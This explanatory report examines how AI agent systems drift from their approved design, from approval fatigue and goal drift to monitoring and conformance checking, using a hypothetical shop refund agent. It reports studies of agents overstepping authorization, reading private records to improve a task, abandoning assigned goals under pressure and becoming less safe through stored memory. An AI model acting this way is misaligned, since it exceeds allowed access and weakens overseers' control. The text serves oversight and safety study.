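Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. The company's remedy is an automated classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on several plans. A company whose approved design requires a person to approve every command would have drifted from that design on that day, however well the classifier works, unless it had locked the old setting.

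Saved approvals are also common. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking them, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says the new mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command but leaves them in the settings file. They apply again when the user switches to another mode, so a months-old rule can take effect again without anyone deciding to restore it.

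### What programmers say, and what reviewers do

Surveys find that some people pay less attention over time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

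Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign of what the user wants. This is a good reason to be wary of a harness that offers to remember an answer after the tenth identical click, since by then the user may be answering without reading.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not. The survey can't establish why, though heavier users may both see more incidents and approve more freely.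 Whatever the reason, the finding gives little support to the idea that warning staff about risks will keep them attentive.

All of this is self-reported except for Anthropic's data. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked behaviour over time in a related task, the review of code that agents submit to public projects. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions, 11,429 reviews in total. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything.

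Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Yu and colleagues regard this as a sign of habituation, meaning that reviewers respond less to something they have seen many times. But reviewers usually write less when they approve a change than when they object, so the drop could also result from more approvals. The researchers also had no measure of the code's quality, and a higher approval rate would be reasonable if the agents were improving.

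Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and found that the comments reviewers did write were about as long, specific and varied late in their experience as at the beginning. The approval rate also rose steadily, with no point at which reviewers suddenly gave up. This pattern fits slow habituation and growing, justified trust equally well.

### Supervising less or supervising differently

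Anthropic's February study offers a more favourable explanation of automatic approval. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of its turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something needs correcting. This may well be better supervision than routinely approving each step.

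The reasons for the interruptions make this less reassuring about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. People seem to pay more attention to whether the agent is doing the job they want than to whether a particular command is dangerous. The high rejection rate for plans fits this pattern.

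Supervisors can also set rules in advance, but this has not clearly worked better. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. They set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the work, and participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

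Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved actions that the user had set the agent to take without asking. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the request for approval showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Incident reports leave out the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so they can't show how much it raises the risk.

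Watching an agent and interrupting it is easiest to justify where mistakes are easy to undo. Programmers, for example, can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The shop's agent sends such emails all day and also pays out money. By the time staff notice a bad refund and interrupt, the payment has usually gone through.

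## Does an agent drift simply by running for a long time?

In every case so far, someone or something changed part of the agent system, even if only by restarting it or saving an approval. A stronger claim is that agents get worse with use even when nobody changes them.

An agent's behaviour can change with use only if something builds up, such as the text of one long conversation or task, or notes that the agent carries from one task to the next. Using a language model doesn't alter the model, which computes each answer from the text it receives. If the online shop's agent starts every conversation with the same system prompt and saves nothing afterwards, its thousandth conversation begins exactly as its first did.

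### The Agent Stability Index

An often repeated figure, a 42% fall in task success, comes from Abhishek Rath's *Agent Drift* (January 2026). The paper describes three kinds of drift in multi-agent systems. In semantic drift, the output moves away from the original intent, as when a financial agent's reports gradually stress opportunities over risks. In coordination drift, the agents get worse at working together, for example because a router sends too much work to one agent. In behavioural drift, an agent develops new habits, such as keeping interim results in the chat history instead of in its memory tool.

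Rath proposes detecting all three with an Agent Stability Index, which compares an agent's recent behaviour with its first 20 interactions. The index combines twelve metrics in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability.

| Group | Weight | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (C) | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use (T) | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, inputs |
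| Coordination between agents (I) | 0.25 | Agreement, messages per handoff, keeping to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries (B) | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, human interventions |

If a bar stands for the average of a group's three metrics, the index is

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}$$

The software calculates it over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

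An average like this can hide a serious change. If the score for human interventions fell to zero and every other score stayed perfect, the index would still be about 0.93. If the whole boundaries group fell to zero, it would be 0.80, which would still not trigger an alarm. The index also uses the agent's own early behaviour as its baseline, so an agent that broke the approved design from its first day would count as stable.

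The 42% figure is the relative difference between a success rate of 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. Both rates come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled the agents on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The measured decline therefore depends on the rules of the simulation, as do the finding that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and the 81.5% reduction in drift that Rath projects from three combined remedies.

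The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classed systems that scored below 0.70 on the index as drifted and those above 0.85 as stable. Since the index includes human interventions and agreement between agents, the drifted group was almost certain to have more interventions and conflicts. Rath lists both among the effects of drift.

Rath's results are better read as a hypothesis than as measurements of deployed agents. The abstract says only that drift "could lead to" such losses, but other passages refer to "our data" and to observation windows of 18 months, which could easily mislead a reader. Two of the mechanisms Rath suggests are that old and irrelevant text crowds out what matters, and that a model imitates its own earlier output, so small biases grow. Researchers have tested versions of both ideas on real models.

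### Goal drift and imitation

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the objective it was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it by having four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They set a goal in the system prompt, such as minimising carbon emissions, and used news articles and emails from stakeholders to push the agent towards profit instead. They scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks that served its goal than it did without that pressure.

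When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only that goal reduced drift in every case. Emails that appealed to the models' helpfulness caused more drift than blunt demands did, and a persistent customer might make similar appeals to the shop.

In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

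Arike and colleagues then tested whether text length caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for nearly all models, so length alone doesn't explain it. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own turns with random text. Drift rose with the number of these turns, which suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

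Newer models did better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 was resilient in all the stock-trading tests. Most models recovered much better in a hospital triage simulation, so the effect depends on the task. The shop could have this problem if its harness passed difficult conversations, including a cheap model's mistakes, to a better model.

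Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt partway through a run, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. So if the shop's staff tighten the refund rules at noon, the agent may keep applying the old rules in a conversation that began that morning, even though the prompt on file is correct.

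*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that agents tended to violate their instructions more often as a run went on, particularly under pressure. Violations were also more common when the instructions conflicted with values the models hold strongly, such as security and privacy.

### Runs of a thousand calls and more

The newest models seem to stay on task during long runs. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from an empty folder, which took hours and around a thousand model calls per game. The harness condensed the history several times during each run. The researchers sampled operations from each quarter of a run, and a language model judged whether each one still served the task. It judged that 100% did for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the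 largest games, Kimi K3's share was lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5%, and was 96.2% in the last.

GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end of the largest games, when the share of operations that fitted the plan fell to 91.4%. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, and the task's scope had typically grown since the agent wrote its plan. Bai and colleagues call this adaptation, which seems right, since the original plan was no longer current.

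These results are less reassuring about safeguards. The games gave the agents no reason to abandon their goal, and in the few real violations the agents broke rules about how to work, such as by starting to code when told only to plan. Much of an approved design consists of rules like that. The shop's agent could remember that its job is to help customers and still forget to ask for proof of damage.

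*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studied restrictions that stop working when an agent resumes an earlier task, even without an attacker. The failure appeared in all seven models tested on 412 matched cases, and its rate reached 11.5% on GPT-5.5. Restoring the restriction to that model's input and checking each action before it ran eliminated the observed failures.

When long runs go wrong, the decline may not be gradual. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection to how full the context window was.

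*ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift, a change in the character a model presents, during long coding sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already showed it at step 1, so running for a long time can't have caused it. Sonnet 4.6 showed it by step 25, and Opus 4.1 didn't show it at all within 1,500 steps.

### Overstepping without being asked

An agent can exceed its permissions because doing so helps with the task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but it also reads private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

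They built 648 such tasks in seven domains, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. The shortcuts crossed one of four boundaries, which concerned the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the request, and how long it should continue. The temptation came from details in the tools' replies, which never told the agent to do anything. A program counted a run as drifting if it contained a forbidden call, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. The full evaluation covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. These six models show the range:

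| Model | Task success | Drift rate | Success without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |

More capable models drifted more, partly because an agent that gets little done has few chances to overstep. The model with the most drift-free successes was middling in capability. The need to cross boundaries to finish tasks doesn't explain the pattern, because on 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run succeeded without crossing one. Model size doesn't explain it either, because the largest of the five Qwen models drifted least, though all five completed 90% to 93% of tasks.

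The rates hardly varied when Cao and colleagues ran the tests four times, with a standard deviation below two percentage points for every model. For the three models that drifted most, a task that led to drift once did so in about 83% to 86% of runs. An agent that oversteps on a task will therefore probably do so again if it repeats that task.

The rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, since every task contained a temptation. Cao and colleagues also kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed a boundary. Qwen3.6-35B, which has the highest drift rate, was one of the two models in those trials, so the selection may have inflated its rate.

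These results also don't show that agents get worse over time. Every run was a single session, and the most common violation, reading too much data, came fairly early. Other kinds came later, partly because the researchers had placed the temptations in the replies to earlier, permitted steps. On its first day, the shop's agent might read a customer's entire order history to answer a question about one kettle. None of the five claims in the shop's approved design forbids this, so it would be a gap in the design that testing before approval could have found.

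Clear instructions may matter more than the length of a conversation. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), agents chose whom to contact while a series of messages pressed them to go further. In all 15 runs with a clearly stated purpose, the agent made at least one search that dropped an authorised limit, but it contacted people outside the limits in only two. With six messages instead of three, it did so in four of 15 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. With a vague purpose and the same pressure, it did so in 13 of 15. A reviewer who looked only at the emails sent would have missed most of the problem, because the searches had already dropped authorised limits.

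### Where a restriction can be lost

A rule can appear in the system prompt and still have no effect on the action it concerns. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift and identifies five points where a multi-agent system can lose a restriction. The examples here apply these points to the shop.

| Point | Their term | Example |
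|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory drift | A saved note shortens "refund opened items only if faulty" to "refund opened items" |
| Delegation | Authority drift | A helper agent that should only look up an order also receives the refund tool |
| Messages and tools | Information-flow drift | A lookup sends the customer's address to the warehouse, which needs only the order number |
| Logging | Accountability drift | The log records a refund but not the decision that allowed it |
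| Optimisation | Utility-induced drift | Staff tune the agent for customer ratings, and it stops asking for proof of damage |

Li, Ma and colleagues derived the five points in their framework for finding failures from the places where agent systems hand rules on. They didn't count how often each point fails. Their only data come from replaying 4,979 existing records of agents at work. Filtering the final answer cut the share of records that leaked private information in that answer from 27.2% to 2.9%, but 68.8% still leaked it in messages between agents. Also checking the messages and shared memory cut the overall leak rate to 5.7%. The replay covers only information flow and logging, and it doesn't compare early steps with late ones, so it can't show whether restrictions weaken as a run continues.

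### Agents that write their own memory

Long use does change the system when an agent saves text or code that it will use again. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the usual mechanism. The agent stores past tasks that went well or received good feedback and retrieves them as a guide when a similar task arrives.

Suppose the shop's agent saves highly rated conversations as examples. Customers who receive a refund probably give better ratings, so most of the saved examples will end in refunds. When the next customer reports a cracked kettle, the agent's input will include several of these examples. The input will have shifted towards granting refunds even though nobody has edited the prompt.

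*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls harmful changes of this kind misevolution. In one of its tests, unsafe behaviour appeared only when the models could draw on stored experience. In a longer test in a service setting, the agent remained stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The paper suggests that a specific incident in the agent's experience can trigger such a drop in safety. If so, several good monthly reviews would be weak evidence that the agent will stay safe the next month.

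An agent can become less safe even when its stored experience contains nothing harmful. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) let agents learn only from harmless tasks, including chores in a simulated home, and tested their safety every 20 steps. Attacks succeeded much more often after the early steps, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

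In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe responses dropped substantially when the models answered the same questions without the memory. The researchers had built that memory themselves to represent the result of earlier use, so the experiment shows the effect a bad memory can have but doesn't measure how often agents produce one.

Some agents also write and keep their own tools, or adopt tools from public code collections. If the shop's agent saved a script for resending failed refunds, it would have a fourth tool, and claim 1 would be false even though no engineer had changed anything. An agent with permission to edit its own instructions could make claim 5 false in the same way.

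### Single runs and months of deployment

The experiments on goal drift, authorization and long tasks cover single runs, and even a thousand model calls may take only a few hours. The memory studies follow a series of tasks, but in test environments. *Agent Drift* covers up to 18 months, but only in simulation. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) covers months of real use of an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1.

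Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews between March and August 2026. The raw scores barely changed, but a much stricter reviewer had joined in May. After adjusting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability had risen by about half a standard deviation. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues.

The upward trend was just as strong when the researchers looked only at the stretches between the firm's three updates in that period, so the updates don't seem to fully explain the improvement. Wear would have produced a decline in those stretches. The improvement wasn't steady, though, as the estimated rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August.

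Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, changes unrelated to any recorded update could be as large as the biggest change they saw around an update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts. The supplier may have altered the model without renaming it, and the firm may have changed settings that its code repository doesn't record. The applicants also changed, with software jobs rising from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. If the shop's agent showed similar changes in its results, the shop would have to check for changes in its supplier's model, its settings and its customers before it could attribute them to how long the agent had been running.

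## How can the running system be compared with its design?

The online shop can check whether its agent system has changed by comparing it with the approved design. Software engineers call this a conformance check. *Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) introduced the best-known method, and the participants at the four financial companies used a later version of it.

Engineers often sketch a system as boxes and arrows, and these sketches are almost always inaccurate. A program can derive an accurate diagram from the code, but it may look quite different from the one the engineers have in mind. The 1995 method keeps the engineers' diagram and marks where the code differs from it.

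### How a reflexion model works

The method has five steps, which Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1997), in *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models*, set out roughly as follows:

1. An engineer states the intended model, which rarely has more than a dozen or two components, and the links between them.
2. A program extracts facts from the real system, such as which function calls which.
3. The engineer writes a mapping, which assigns the functions or files in those facts to components of the model.
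4. A program uses the mapping to turn the facts into links between components, and compares these with the intended links.
5. The engineer investigates the differences, corrects the model or the mapping if necessary, and runs the comparison again.

If $D$ is the set of links in the design and $F$ is the set of links found in the system, the program sorts them like this:

$$\text{agreements} = D \cap F \qquad \text{unexpected links} = F \setminus D \qquad \text{missing links} = D \setminus F$$

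Murphy and colleagues call these convergences, divergences and absences.

Their main example is NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code. A developer who knew how Unix systems usually manage memory, but didn't know NetBSD, drew the components such systems typically have and the calls between them. A program then extracted more than 15,000 calls from the code. The mapping from code to components took only seven lines, because one line could assign every function in any file with "pager" in its name to a component called Pager, and because the developer left out the parts of the system of no interest.

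The developer had expected the pager, which moves data between memory and disk, to call the file system. The comparison showed no such calls, but it did show calls from the file system to the pager. After studying them, the developer concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager, which is useful to know before changing either. The session took an hour, not counting the time spent extracting the calls.

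In this case the diagram was wrong, not the code, because the diagram was only an informed guess. Other uses were closer to a review of an approved design. In a tool for restructuring programs, the comparison revealed a few places where the code broke the intended layers. An industrial partner compared a 6,000-line subsystem with a design diagram that predated the implementation, and every link matched.

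The largest example was Microsoft's spreadsheet Excel, with about 1.2 million lines of code. An engineer who wanted to extract a component from Excel ran the comparison several times a day for four weeks, and the mapping grew to more than 1,600 entries. The University of Washington's *A refined Reflexion Model* reports that one of the later models covered 99% of 131,042 calls and data references. *Assisting an Experimental Reengineering of Excel with Reflexion Models* (Murphy and Notkin, 1996) reports that the engineer planned the work faster and with more confidence than conventional techniques were expected to allow. This is one person's judgement of one project, but the example shows that the method can handle a large system.

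Many inconsistencies remained unexamined at the end, almost all of them in parts of Excel that didn't matter for the task. Someone reviewing an agent system can also skip parts that don't matter for the review, provided those parts contain no safeguards.

### The support agent, link by link

The shop's approved design allows four links. The agent may call the order lookup, send refund requests to the policy check, and call the email tool. The policy check may pass the requests it allows to the refund tool. A reviewer takes the facts from the harness's settings and a week of logs, and maps them to these components:

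| Fact | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called `get_order` | Agent → order lookup | Agreement |
| The agent's refund requests went to `check_refund` | Agent → policy check | Agreement |
| `check_refund` passed allowed requests to the payment service | Policy check → refund | Agreement |
| A tool called `resend_refund` made 12 payments with no policy decision | Agent → refund | Unexpected |
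| The settings include `search_web`, and the agent used it | Agent → web search | Unexpected |
| Neither the settings nor the logs mention `send_email` | Agent → email | Missing |

The direct link to the refund tool is the most urgent problem because it makes claim 2 false. Perhaps an engineer turned the copied script for failed refunds into a tool. The reviewer should close this link immediately, for example by removing the tool's access to the payment service, and then apply the refund policy to each of the 12 payments. Adding the link to the diagram would be the wrong fix unless the person who accepted the risk of wrong refunds also accepts unchecked refunds.

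The web search tool makes claim 1 false, but it may be useful. The reviewer should switch it off until someone with authority has assessed it. Reading the logged searches would also be sensible, since the agent may have sent customers' names or addresses to the search company. The search results also matter because they put text written by strangers into the model's input.

The email link could be missing for several reasons, and the reviewer should find out which applies before changing anything. The email company may have renamed its tool, so the calls are in the log but the mapping doesn't include the new name. Murphy and colleagues point out that a missing link can mean only that a line is missing from the mapping. The quickest check is to list the facts that the mapping left out. If the list includes a tool called `send_message`, the reviewer should correct the mapping and compare the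 new tool definition with the baseline, since claim 5 is now false.

Alternatively, the harness may have failed to connect to the email company when it last started, so customers are receiving nothing. The fix is then to restore the connection. Or emails may be going out by a route that the shop doesn't log. The email company's records would help distinguish these cases.

The agreements also need checking, because a single fact is enough to produce one. The link from the policy check to the refund tool would count as an agreement even if nine refunds in ten reached the tool by another route. To test claim 2, the reviewer still has to match each payment to a decision.

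An agreement also doesn't show what kind of link exists. A policy check that records its result but never blocks a refund would produce the same arrow as one that does block refunds. Murphy and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by assigning types to links. In a comparison for the gcc compiler, one link from the engineer's diagram appeared to be present. Once the engineer specified that it had to consist of function calls, the comparison reported it as missing, because the code contained only references to shared data. The shop could likewise specify that the harness must wait for the policy check's decision, and count only records that show it waiting.

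### Where the facts come from

Facts about an agent system can come from its source code, its deployed configuration or records of what it did, and the best source depends on the claim being checked. *Agentic Generation and Evolution of Knowledge Models* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) suggests analysing code or deployment files to check a system's structure. To check its behaviour, the paper suggests running the system in a test environment or monitoring it in production.

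| Source | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Routes that exist in the code, used or not | Which settings are live, or how outside tools work |
| Deployed configuration | Tools and permissions that are switched on | What a component does when it runs |
| Execution records | What happened, and in what order | Routes nobody used and events nobody logged |

The shop's `resend_refund` tool shows why a reviewer may need all three. The configuration lists the tool, but its name doesn't suggest anything improper. The source code shows that the tool calls the payment service without the policy check, and the payment records show that it has already paid 12 customers.

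Reviewers can also compare the sources with each other. If a tool appears in the configuration but never in the logs, the shop can probably remove it without affecting anyone. If a payment appears in the payment company's records but not in the agent's log, either logging has failed or something else is making payments.

### Dependency rules tested at every build

A yearly comparison would leave most drift undiscovered for months. Source code is easy to check more often. *A Dependency Constraint Language* (2009) describes a small special-purpose language in which architects write structural constraints, and a program that looks for code that violates them. ArchUnit, a free library for Java, runs such rules as ordinary tests. If a team runs its tests at every build, a forbidden dependency will make a test fail, as a bug would.

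The rules are fairly readable. For example, one in ArchUnit's guide says that only controllers and other services may access services. ArchUnit can also derive rules from a component diagram, so a team doesn't have to state its design twice. If the shop's harness were in Java, an engineer could write a rule that only the refund tool may use the code that calls the payment service, and another that only the policy check may use the refund tool. With these rules in place, the build would have failed when someone added `resend_refund`.

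Such a test can easily check less than it appears to. When ArchUnit checks code against a diagram, one of its settings ignores any dependency on something the diagram doesn't contain. This keeps trivial dependencies on standard libraries out of the results, but it would also hide the web search tool, which is missing from the diagram because nobody approved it.

Another weakness of rules about what may use a component is that they hold even when nothing uses it. If an update removed every call to the policy check, a rule that only the agent may call it would still hold. To detect the missing call, the shop needs a test that requires the call to exist.

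Old code may have hundreds or thousands of violations when a team introduces its first rule. ArchUnit therefore lets the team "freeze" a rule. The first run records all existing violations, and later runs report only new ones. When someone fixes a violation, ArchUnit removes it from the record, so later runs will report it if it returns.

Freezing is better suited to untidy code than to missing safeguards. If `resend_refund` already existed when the shop froze its rules, the tests would pass from then on. ArchUnit also has a setting that re-records all current violations as accepted, which an engineer in a hurry could use to get a release through. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping the record of accepted violations in version control and requiring approval for every addition.

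Murphy and colleagues' tool has a more cautious way to set aside a known difference. An engineer can hide a link after investigating it, but the link reappears if its status or the calls behind it change. If the shop approved one exceptional use of the payment service, a second use would make the link reappear for review.

### What code checkers miss

Even a good rule works only if the checking program can find the dependencies. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017) tested ten checkers on Java code that contained 34 types of dependency. On average, the checkers reported 77% of the dependencies in this test and 72% in a second test on a module of the open-source program FreeMind. The checkers' results differed widely, and ten types of dependency were particularly hard to detect.

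These figures are almost ten years old, so current checkers may be better. But a checker that can't recognise a certain type of dependency will miss it every time, even if the test runs every night. These gaps matter least where many calls make up one link, because finding any one of them reveals the link, but a single call is enough to bypass a safeguard, and the checker may miss it.

Even a perfect code checker would miss some of an agent's links. If the list of tools comes from an outside server, a program that reads only the shop's code can't determine which tools are on it.

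### Configuration drift in the cloud

Many companies use infrastructure as code, which means they describe their servers, networks and permissions in files, and a tool sets up the real ones to match. Configuration drift is a mismatch that develops between the live setup and the files. According to *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), drift can begin during setup, when a bug leaves a resource incomplete, or afterwards, when software updates itself or an engineer makes an emergency change by hand.

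Some tools already check for drift continuously. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (Mamatin and Salov, 2026) describes two of them, Argo CD and Flux, which work with Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many servers. They compare the live system with files in version control and can correct the system to match them. Two other tools, Gatekeeper and Kyverno, can block a forbidden setting before it takes effect.

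These tools enforce the current files, which may differ from the approved design. If an engineer at the shop added the web search tool to the file without approval, Argo CD would help deploy it and then report that everything matches. The shop therefore has to control who can edit the files, or separately compare them with the approved version.

Mamatin and Salov built a checker called Archer, which compares the live system with a model that engineers write and can also edit as a diagram. It reports differences but doesn't repair them. They tested it on three small example applications, changing one thing at a time in either the live system or the model, such as removing a service or redirecting a link.

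| Kind of mismatch | Planted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Component added or removed | 31 | 28 |
| Property changed | 20 | 18 |
| Link broken or added | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 55 |

There was also one false alarm. The misses probably happened largely because Archer recognises only a few kinds of storage.

A detection rate of 92% is encouraging but can't be applied to real drift. Mamatin and Salov tested only mismatches in things Archer can represent, and they judged the results themselves. Archer can't represent access permissions or network policies, so it can't detect changes to them, and these changes don't count as misses. These settings are some of the most important for the shop because they can determine whether a component can reach the payment service without going through the policy check.

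Archer can also generate a first model from the live system. This saves work, but the model includes any drift that has already happened. The shop could use it as a record of how the system currently runs, but someone would still have to compare it with what the shop approved.

Configuration also shows little of the state that builds up while the system runs. In the study by Xia and colleagues, for example, the order of plugins depended on earlier restarts.

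### Paths that nobody has used

Execution records avoid some of these problems, because they show what the system really did under its actual settings and state. Their main weakness is that they contain only what happened. Suppose one refund in 1,000 takes a route without a policy check, perhaps only when the payment service is slow to respond. The probability that 500 refunds include no example of this is

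$$0.999^{500} \approx 61\%$$

so a reviewer who found a policy decision for every one of those refunds could easily conclude that claim 2 was true.

The shop can use the other sources to decide what to test. If the source code contains a route for slow responses, an engineer can simulate a slow response in a test copy of the system and submit a refund that the policy forbids. Such tests are worth repeating after a restart or a change of settings, which can alter the route.

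The tests also have to use the action the claim is about. The shop would learn nothing about refunds if the order lookup rejected a request, as with the blocked file read in the study by Xia and colleagues.

### Rules written in prose

Some rules do not appear as links in the diagram, so comparing links would not reveal a change to them. Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to ask for proof of damage before it requests a refund, and the policy check considers only the amount and the order date. If someone deleted the sentence about proof, all the components and arrows in the diagram would stay the same.

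Comparing the prompt with the baseline would reveal that the sentence had been deleted, but checking whether the agent follows the sentence when it is present requires repeated tests of its behaviour.

The most reliable solution is to move the rule into code. The refund form could have a field for a photo, and the policy check could refuse any damaged-item request that doesn't include one. A program can then check that the field is never empty, although it can't easily determine whether the photo shows a cracked kettle.

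Where this isn't possible, a language model can help translate the rule or judge whether the agent followed it. Ghimire and Damian used a model only to translate dependency rules, a step a person could inspect, and used an ordinary program to search the code.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can read a design document, settings and logs together, while an ordinary program needs a precise format for each. This makes a language model an attractive checker for agent systems, where much of the design is text, but there is little evidence about how accurate it would be.

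Abuzakuk and colleagues provide the most relevant measurements. Their system, RIVA, uses two language-model agents to check whether live infrastructure matches its specification. A verifier agent chooses a property to check, a tool agent writes and runs commands to collect evidence, and the verifier interprets that evidence. The verifier cannot reach a conclusion about a property until the tool agent has tested it in a set number of different ways (two in the main experiment).

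This rule guards against faulty tools. If a tool for fetching logs returns nothing, a single agent can't tell whether the system logged nothing or the tool is broken. Reading the log files directly on the server gives a second result to compare with the first.

Researchers tested RIVA against a single agent on AIOpsLab, a set of tasks in which the agent has to detect a fault in a cloud application, locate it or explain its cause. Both used the open model gpt-oss-120b. In the tests with a faulty tool, either the log tool or the performance-data tool returned empty text.

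| Condition | Single agent | RIVA |
|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 28.0% | 43.8% |
| One faulty tool | 27.3% | 50.0% |

RIVA did better in both conditions. Abuzakuk and colleagues studied the agents' steps and attribute most of the improvement with working tools to the division of labour, because a single agent often lost track of its goal after many failed commands.

The averages are hard to interpret more precisely than that. RIVA scored higher with a faulty tool than without one, for no obvious reason. The two averages may cover different mixes of tasks, or the differences may be partly due to chance.

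Neither system was accurate enough to rely on. With working tools, the single agent was right on only 50% of the detection tasks, in which it just had to say whether something had gone wrong. Current models are much more capable than gpt-oss-120b and would probably do better. The tasks also involved faults that the benchmark introduced into an application, so they measure troubleshooting more directly than comparison with an approved design.

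False alarms are another problem. When Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to look for contradictions in edited prompts, they confirmed only about 7% of the cases it flagged. Their study dates from 2024, and a newer model might be more selective. Still, a reviewer who has to read about 14 reports to find one real problem may stop reading them carefully.

Checking each property in two ways, as RIVA does, is useful regardless of the model, but the two checks have to be independent. If the shop's checker searched the agent's log and then read the harness's summary of that log, it would miss an unlogged refund both times. The payment company's records would be a better second source.

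Zhang and colleagues propose giving language models a larger role. In their design, one group of agents looks for differences between a model of the system and the running system, and another decides whether to change the system, the model or both. They acknowledge that making this decision by hand would probably require an expert. They describe a vision and don't measure how often the agents would decide correctly.

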